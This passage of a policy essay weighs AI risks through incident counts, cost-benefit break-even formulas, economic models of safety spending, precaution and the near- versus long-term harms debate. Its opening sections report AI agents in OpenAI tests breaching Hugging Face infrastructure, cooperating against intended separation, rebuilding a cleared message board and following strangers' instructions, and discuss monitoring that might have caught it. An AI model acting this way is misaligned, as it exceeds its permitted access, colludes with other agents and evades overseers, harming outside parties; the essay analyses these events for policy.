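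If the groups were of about equal size, those percentages amount to four people and five. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI help doubling the chance of success or halving it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since been released. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, which may matter more because they start much closer to being able to cause harm.

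### Early loss of control or ordinary negligence?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and says current models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports that the company concluded alignment failed as much as security did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

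IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on OpenAI's poor monitoring and governance. The Breakthrough Journal writers, who doubt predictions of AI doom, similarly see an engineering failure. Both sides can explain the main findings:

| Finding | As an early sign of loss of control | As a failure of security and oversight |
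|---|---|---|
| Agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant to separate them | Training can produce cooperation that nobody asked for | OpenAI gave them a shared service that they could misuse |
| They rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI clearing it | Agents can find new routes faster than people close old ones | OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood the problem |
| Staff saw warning signs in May and June | People may not grasp what large groups of agents are doing | The warnings did not lead the right people to act |
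| Some agents objected to the attack or refused to join | Others took instructions from strangers and carried on | Training can teach agents to stop or ask for help |

OpenAI's later experiments support the second interpretation. When the company gave the model the instructions and software it already used in the customer version, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But according to the non-profit's complaint, about 700 agents joined the attack, and even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven.

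Similarly, in the New South Wales case, monitoring shortened the delay, as one would expect if the remedy were known, but it did not prevent the access. The second interpretation better explains why these particular breaches happened, and the available remedies clearly help. It is still unclear whether those remedies will keep up with more capable agents.

The externality argument depends little on which interpretation is right. If the breach was entirely due to poor security, OpenAI could have prevented it with measures it already understood, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because OpenAI had not taken them. Hugging Face did not choose that risk and earned nothing from it. The more ordinary the failure, the more it resembles river pollution from a factory that didn't want to pay for a filter.

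OpenAI has certainly become more careful, and a sceptic of regulation could reply that it has learned its lesson through considerable losses. But outsiders bore some of those losses, and Anthropic's incidents show that OpenAI was not the only developer with something to learn.

### The missing count of uses

We can't calculate how dangerous AI is per use from a list of incidents, because the list leaves out uses where nothing went wrong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. These figures suggest that such break-ins are rare, but neither company has published enough to calculate a rate.

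Suppose a developer finds 20 serious break-ins in two billion agent runs, or one in every hundred million. If the number of runs then grows tenfold and the number of break-ins doubles to 40, each run is one-fifth as likely to involve a break-in, but twice as many outsiders are harmed. The rate is the better measure of whether the technology is improving, but decisions about how much protection the public needs should be based on the total.

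The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI and Anthropic both found old break-ins when they reviewed their records, so a burst of disclosures in the second half of 2026 doesn't prove that agents suddenly became more dangerous. A developer that never searches could have no publicly known incidents. According to The Decoder, researchers at METR say they would need extensive access to models, transcripts and training data to learn how often such behaviour occurs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. Calculating a rate would also require records of runs without incidents.

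Even a good count would apply only to similar uses. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, warned that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. OpenAI's hundredfold difference supports this. A rate from tests with the safeguards off would greatly exaggerate the danger when customers use the same model, and a rate from customer use would understate the danger of the tests.

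Some harms might have happened without AI, so to measure its effect we need to compare outcomes with and without it as well as count cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. We can't tell from that figure or the number of lawsuits whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

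The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about very rare disasters. If two billion similar runs have produced none, standard statistics can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance higher than about 1.5 in a billion per run. At that rate, another ten billion runs would cause 15 catastrophes on average. The true chance could be far lower, or zero, and the calculation no longer applies once developers replace the models with more capable ones.

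## How small or uncertain can a catastrophic risk be and still justify action?

Officials can't determine from past incidents how likely a catastrophe is, but they can work out how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. A tiny reduction is often enough to justify a cheap rule. Expensive rules are harder to justify, and so are rules against dangers that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

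### What a rule has to achieve

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States, is based on what people will pay for safety. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers either ask people directly or study their behaviour, such as how much they spend on bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

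A measure is worth its cost when

Δp × L × V > C

where Δp is the amount by which it cuts the probability of the event, L is the number of lives at stake, V is the value of a statistical life and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and is aimed at an event that would kill one million Americans. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $10 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it makes the event less likely by 1 in 10,000. The same rule would need to achieve much more against a smaller disaster and much less against a larger one:

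| Deaths if the event happens | Value of the lives | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 340 million (every American) | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 3.4 million |

The last figure looks absurd until one divides the cost by the population. A $1 billion rule costs each American about $3.

The calculation also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk. If compulsory audits would prevent one in twenty of the events that kill a million people, they are justified only if the chance of such an event is at least 1 in 500, which is still very unlikely. If they would prevent only one in a thousand, the chance would have to be at least 10 per cent.

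C includes all of the rule's costs, not just the paperwork. If the rule also delayed medical advances worth $9 billion, its total cost would be $10 billion and the break-even cut in risk would rise to 1 in 1,000.

### How much should a country spend?

The break-even rule judges one measure at a time, while *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), asks what share of its income a whole country should spend on the problem. Jones begins with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of them.

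In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. The best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the effectiveness of the spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180.

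Jones then chooses values he considers cautious. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. This calculation puts no value on future generations.

A fuller version of the model describes how spending reduces the risk. In the central case, extinction has a 1 per cent chance over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that it would be best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the best figure is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year.

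The best amount to spend can also be zero, if the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the central case, it is zero when the starting risk is 0.1 per cent. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and spending nothing was best in a third of them. Across all the simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP.

These optimal figures are too high by the break-even rule. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person. In the central case, it would cut each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return less than they cost.

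The discrepancy arises because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, a life is worth 18, not 180. With that correction, the best spending in the central case is zero. The optimum of 15.8 per cent then applies to an extinction risk of 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent to a risk of 5 per cent. The rough bound of 1.8 per cent becomes a total for the decade, or about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, which is still more than $50 billion for the United States.

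Jones's main conclusion has not changed since. The abstract of the book-chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still says that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026) repeated the average of about 8 per cent in an article for Stanford's business school. But in slides for a February talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gave a lower figure of a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, which he called easy to justify.

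If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the spending would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Jones's central assumptions imply a cut about a third that size. They may understate what the first few billion dollars would achieve, because he sets the effectiveness of spending by imagining what a whole year's GDP would achieve. A field with few researchers and many untried ideas could make faster progress at the start.

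Jones told Gilson that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to do something, and the break-even rule supports him when the measure is cheap. But justifying spending a sixth of the economy on AI safety would require a belief about the risk that many people would call extreme.

### A case without longtermism

Some advocates of reducing existential risk appeal to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a major moral priority. They argue that if humanity survives, trillions of people might live good lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be enormously valuable.

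Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. It would justify raising taxes, cutting medical care and building sealed colonies underground for minute reductions in risk. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments now do, even if future generations don't count.

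Their example is a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion and assume that the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

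1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

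The programme is therefore worth its cost even under assumptions that are mostly unfavourable to it. About four-fifths of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth more than the programme costs.

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. On the same assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

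The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a very large number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

The case for the pandemic measures is much firmer. Pandemics as bad as the coronavirus happen about once a century. If each costs the country $16 trillion, reducing the annual chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. We have no comparable history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a benefit.

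### The cost of going without AI

A rule that delays AI also delays any benefits it would bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

In the simplest version of the model, using advanced AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Whether people should accept that risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use AI for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the same people should not use AI at all.

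Most economists think extra consumption loses value faster than this. Under one standard assumption of that kind, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Longer lives change the result much more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth to 10 per cent a year and then if it also halves the annual death rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent:

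| Aversion to risk | AI raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| High | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The value of each extra decade of life falls more slowly than the value of each extra car. Someone who expects AI to double life expectancy is also comparing one risk of death with another, because refusing the technology would mean accepting the higher death rate permanently.

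These figures compare adopting AI with never having it. They don't imply that people should accept risk they could avoid with little sacrifice, since a person who would tolerate a 29 per cent chance of extinction would still prefer 10 per cent. For decisions about how fast to proceed, the relevant comparison is between the benefits lost to a delay and the risk it removes. If AI would save 1 in 200 people every year, a year's delay would lose that many lives. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. For a two-month delay, the threshold is less than a tenth of a point.

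Jones notes that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many would consider extinction worse. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* adds the possibility of a pause and some economic growth without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who refuse AI then give up less.

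In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) extends the argument from longer lives. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise die. On that view, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, and even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best course in his models is to reach the required level of ability quickly and then pause briefly before full use.

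The conclusion depends on whose interests count. Bostrom says in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a complete judgment would have to include important factors he leaves out. The surgery comparison also assumes the patient consents, but a developer that took this gamble would be taking it for everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances and regards the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

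### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a reliable one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that clear evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late to be useful. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, which is why governments spend little on preparing for possibilities such as an alien invasion.

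An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. AI extinction has no past cases and no established theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. If none happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37 per cent chance of that result even if the first was right. It would take many more forecasts to show who was right, yet in a cost-benefit analysis the first forecaster's figure justifies spending ten times as much on prevention.

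This is a serious objection to Jones's estimate of optimal spending, which changes greatly with the starting risk. It weakens the break-even rule less, because officials don't need to know the exact probability if every plausible value leads to the same decision. If reasonable people think a regulation costing $1 billion would reduce the chance of a million deaths by anything from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, it is worthwhile by all their estimates. If their estimates run from zero to 1 in 100, the calculation can't determine whether the regulation is worthwhile.

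Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, suggests that restricting AI might increase the risk. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so nobody can be confident that restrictions would have that effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible, which is also a stricter standard than people apply to insurance. Buying fire insurance is sensible even though a household that never has a fire loses money on it. Similarly, a rule with a modest cost could be worthwhile even if it helped only in a catastrophe that probably won't happen. The standard is most useful for expensive measures, where acting on a mistaken probability estimate could waste a lot of money or do real harm.

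A related worry is that tiny probabilities of vast harm can justify anything. If officials counted ten quadrillion future people at $10 million each, a $1 billion rule would break even by cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 trillion. Anyone who could describe a way for the world to end could then justify a billion-dollar rule to prevent it. In the crudest version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward if you hand it over, or threatens an astronomical harm if you don't.

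Leaving out future generations, as Shulman and Thornley do, limits the stakes, but tiny reductions in risk can still justify action. A $1 billion rule would be justified if it cut the chance of all Americans dying by 1 in 3.4 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether the rule raises or lowers the risk. A licensing rule might prevent a reckless release, or it might drive a developer to a country with weaker oversight. If officials count a 1-in-3.4-million chance of the first, they also have to count a similar chance of the second, and the two could cancel out.

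It is reasonable to ask for a specific account of how a measure would reduce the risk, and for some evidence that each step could work. Monitoring agents during tests meets that standard, since OpenAI believes it would have caught the Hugging Face breach more than a day earlier, while measures against an alien invasion do not. This requirement doesn't set a precise threshold, but it means the size of the harm alone can't justify a measure.

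### Deciding without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, officials may prefer a method that doesn't use probabilities at all. The best-known is maximin, which tells them to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an invented example, a government chooses between no rule and a strict rule, with the following net benefits in billions of dollars:

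| | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 100 | −1,000 |
| **Strict rule** | 60 | −100 |

Maximin favours the strict rule, because losing $100 billion is better than losing $1 trillion. Expected value favours the rule only if the chance that AI proves dangerous is above about 4.3 per cent. Maximin's main weakness is that it favours the rule even if that chance is one in a billion. A person who always followed maximin would never cross a road to collect a prize, because staying at home rules out being hit by a car.

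Maximin also gives no basis for choosing between options that have the same worst outcome. A strict American rule could make human extinction much less likely, but if a foreign developer might still cause it, extinction would be the worst outcome with or without the rule.

The precautionary principle is less rigid. In its usual form, it holds that governments shouldn't postpone action against a serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's risk of extinction. They point out that most experts who warn of this risk don't claim that it is probable. Their argument therefore requires only that scientists can't rule out the risk.

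However, a state could claim to meet a duty to act with measures as different as requiring incident reports and banning superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires, so a government could contest their interpretation.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too. A ban on a medical AI system might prevent an accident but also lead to the deaths of patients the system would have diagnosed. If the principle forbids any action that could cause serious harm, it forbids both banning the system and using it.

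Sunstein instead proposes a catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, only for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators can't reliably estimate its probability. Regulators could then take special precautions, much as people buy insurance at a reasonable price, as long as they consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. The principle supports tests and emergency plans for frontier AI fairly easily, because they cost little compared with a catastrophe. It gives much less guidance about a long pause, because a pause could lead to many deaths if AI would have led to better medicine, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about extinction.

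### The value of waiting

An irreversible decision deserves more caution than its average outcome suggests if waiting will reveal something useful. Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it will produce $20 billion of benefits in the first year and $100 billion afterwards. If it is dangerous, it will do $300 billion of permanent damage.

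Releasing the system now has an expected value of 0.8 × $120 billion − 0.2 × $300 billion, or $36 billion, so the release would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of research would show whether the system is safe, the company could wait and release it only if it is. Waiting would give up the first $20 billion, but its expected value would be 0.8 × $100 billion, or $80 billion.

The result changes if people can switch off a dangerous system after it has done only $30 billion of damage:

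| | Damage is permanent | People can stop the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $36 billion | $90 billion |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | $80 billion | $80 billion |

Releasing the system is a good way to learn about it when people can stop the damage, but when the damage is permanent, they need to learn about it before release. If the year of research would teach them nothing, waiting only postpones the same risk, and the value of waiting falls to $20 billion.

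The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this trade-off for a technology that could spread through many industries while society learns about its dangers. According to Jones's summary, they find that delaying adoption can be best when the technology's harms are irreversible. In their model, gradual adoption is best, and companies that don't bear all the damage adopt too quickly. They also find that a more productive technology can justify slower adoption if the damage it might do grows with its productivity, as could be true of a very powerful AI system.

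The argument for delay applies even when a technology is unlikely to prove harmful, but it assumes that society will learn about any harm before it is too late, which is doubtful for AI. Some dangers might appear only when companies use a system widely, and others only when a system becomes capable enough to hide them. A year's delay is valuable only if researchers use it to learn something that would change the decision.

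Opponents of regulation can make a similar argument for waiting until the dangers are clearer, since rules are also hard to reverse once officials and companies have built their work around them. That difficulty is a good reason to give a rule an expiry date or to start with one that is easy to repeal. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, because governments can usually repeal a law but cannot undo an extinction.

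### How much evidence is enough?

Governments risk either writing rules too early or waiting too long, a choice Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they are unprepared when the danger arrives or can no longer prevent it.

The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about how to handle this dilemma, and nobody in it argues for ignoring evidence. Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and other academics want policy to follow scientific understanding of AI's risks, and governments to help produce that understanding. They favour tests before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

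Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that demands for evidence can become a way to avoid acting. They point to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades asking for more proof while the harm continued. Governments that require strong evidence before regulating will also tend to neglect dangers that are new or hard to study. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to find, study and debate the risks.

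Their proposals therefore overlap a good deal. They disagree more about who should have to prove what while the evidence is incomplete. A strict standard of proof gives an advantage to a developer that keeps its test results secret, because the missing evidence counts in its favour.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responds to that problem in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). It argues that if the main objection to safety rules is a lack of information, governments should start by collecting it. They could ask developers how much they spend on cybersecurity, how many chips they use for training and how they protect whistleblowers, and require them to report serious incidents to outside reviewers. The group says that even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would only be a reason not to make developers pass them, and governments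 could still require developers to run tests and report the results.

This is a good argument for disclosure. In the invented release decision, a test that immediately revealed whether the system was safe would raise the expected value from $36 billion to $96 billion. Real tests are far less reliable, but one would not have to be very good to be worth a few million dollars.

The group is less persuasive when it argues that governments can act against a disaster that has never happened. It cites the geologists who expected Mount St Helens to erupt around 1980, after more than a century of quiet. The geologists had a theory of how volcanoes work, a geological record of earlier eruptions and instruments that could detect the next one coming. Researchers concerned about loss of control have some worrying test results but no comparable theory. The example shows that a long quiet period doesn't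 prove safety, but it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are as well founded as the geologists' were.

Another way to act before the evidence is complete is to make commitments, as Karnofsky suggests, that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a government might require stronger security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about the probability of danger can sometimes agree on such a rule, because a sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold will expect the rule to impose little burden. Committing in advance also reduces the temptation to postpone a decision when a valuable product is nearly ready.

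However, these commitments depend on tests that can show whether a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. A rule that applies only after a test proves danger would have let the company continue. If the rule instead applied whenever a developer could not show its model was safe, the company would have had to add protections or stop. Whoever writes the commitment has to choose between these rules in advance, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about that choice too. The writer also has to decide who can change the commitment later, since Anthropic was able to rewrite its own.

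## How can present harms and long-term risks be weighed in one policy?

A cost-benefit test can show whether a rule is worth having, but a legislature with little time must also decide which dangers to address first. Some critics think talk of extinction has already distorted that choice by drawing attention away from the people AI is harming now.

### The quarrel over distraction

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, call the opposing camps "ethicists" and "doomers". The ethicists worry about discrimination, surveillance and the miserable conditions of many workers who prepare data for AI. Some accuse technology companies of promoting fears of extinction to hide the harm their products already do. Many doomers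 treat present harms as trivial beside the disaster they expect.

The objection to prioritising long-term risks is partly about justice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring existing suffering, much of it in poorer countries. It doesn't dismiss existential risk but objects to ranking it first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) similarly say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme claims about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

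Neglecting rare disasters can be unjust too. Pandemics and economic crises tend to hit poor people hardest, and an AI disaster probably would as well. Its victims can't campaign for protection, because nobody knows who they will be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the Nature editorial by suggesting that people can care about both kinds of risk and the links between them. Its title refers to the principle behind the break-even rule, that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability.

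That principle doesn't refute the charge of distraction, which is a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk attracted investment, critics would still have to show that the investment made people neglect present harms.

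### What happens when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about immediate harms. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British.

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact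 would be.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group:

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
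| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. Only one estimate showed a fall. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Most of the small increases in concern about immediate harms were not significant after that correction either. In the third experiment, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

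The experiments can't exclude a small effect. The published figures for the third one imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in rated impact from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The participants came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender, not a random sample of the public. They read a handful of headlines once, whereas real news coverage can last for years. Hoes was suitably modest when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

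A larger limitation is that people can rate two dangers as serious at once, but an agency has to divide its staff between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Suppose a government agency has 40 investigators and moves ten from discrimination complaints to testing frontier models. The complaints will take longer even if voters care about discrimination as much as before. But fear of extinction might also persuade the government to hire 20 more investigators, some of whom could work on discrimination.

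To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to track budgets, job postings and the time legislators spend on each subject. Comparing the years before and after 2023 wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

Arnold and Toner point out that by August 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which had made little progress. Neither camp was getting much through Congress, so it is hard to argue that one had displaced the other on the agenda. Arnold and Toner think the feud helped industry lobbyists, who opposed both camps. They may be right, although the lobbyists might also have beaten a united coalition.

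Campaigners worried about extinction may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached an enormous audience the following year, but the size of that audience does not show that they led to sustained mobilisation.

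### Four attempts to join the two concerns

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people focused on AI's immediate problems and people focused on its long-term risks need each other's work. Policies and research directions chosen now could shape what happens when AI is much more powerful, so people worried about the distant future should care about them. For instance, an auditor who learns to find bias in a hiring system may develop methods that also help to find dangerous behaviour in an AI agent. People working on immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans made by those studying long-term risks.

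The argument works only where such connections exist. We may learn nothing about superintelligence from a lawsuit that compensates tenants harmed by a faulty screening program. The lawsuit could still be worth bringing, and someone would have to decide whether to spend the money on it or on research into loss of control.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause part of the quarrel. They replace them with four questions, each with a range of possible answers:

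- How advanced are the AI systems that cause the problem?
- How far into the future do the effects reach?
- How certain are the effects?
- How extreme are they?

How soon a technology arrives should be considered separately from how long its effects last. Biased AI systems already exist, but the inequality they cause could last for generations. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become less useful, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 regards extinction as a near-term problem.

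Separating the questions can clear up misunderstandings. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom had not assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed.

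Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme describes priorities without ranking them. Two people might agree that one harm is certain but moderate and another is speculative but extreme, and still disagree about which to prevent. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention moral reasons for this disagreement, such as giving priority to people alive today or to the worst-off, but don't try to settle it. People also have to answer disputed questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens human survival, before they can place a risk on the scale.

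Another approach is to leave the disagreement unresolved. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law. The parties support the same measure for different reasons and don't try to reconcile them. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example, and think the method suits cases where action is urgent but the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

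They suggest using it for rules on military AI, disinformation, manipulation and the publication of risky research. One supporter of publication rules might want to protect vulnerable people from abuse, while another might fear that dangerous systems will eventually become available to everyone. Arnold and Toner propose a similar list for Washington, including independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, clearer liability and more technical experts in government.

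Stix and Maas point out that such agreements can fail. An agreement may be so vague that nobody knows what it requires, as when everyone endorses "responsible AI". It may also collapse when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out how far they agreed. And by ending the argument early, it may keep them from finding a policy both would have preferred.

Groups that support the same policy for different reasons can still disagree over the details of the law. Two groups might both support incident reporting, one to expose discrimination and the other to detect AI agents that resist control, but disagree about what counts as an incident. If the definition covers every biased decision, reports about agents may get lost among millions of others, but a definition limited to agents that resist control would leave out the discrimination the first group wants to expose.

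Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether present harms and long-term risks are separate concerns. In the usual account of existential risk, which she calls "decisive", a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms could make other existential risks worse.

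Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer believe official information, and governments overwhelmed by crises at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though no AI system in the scenario has to be superintelligent or seek power.

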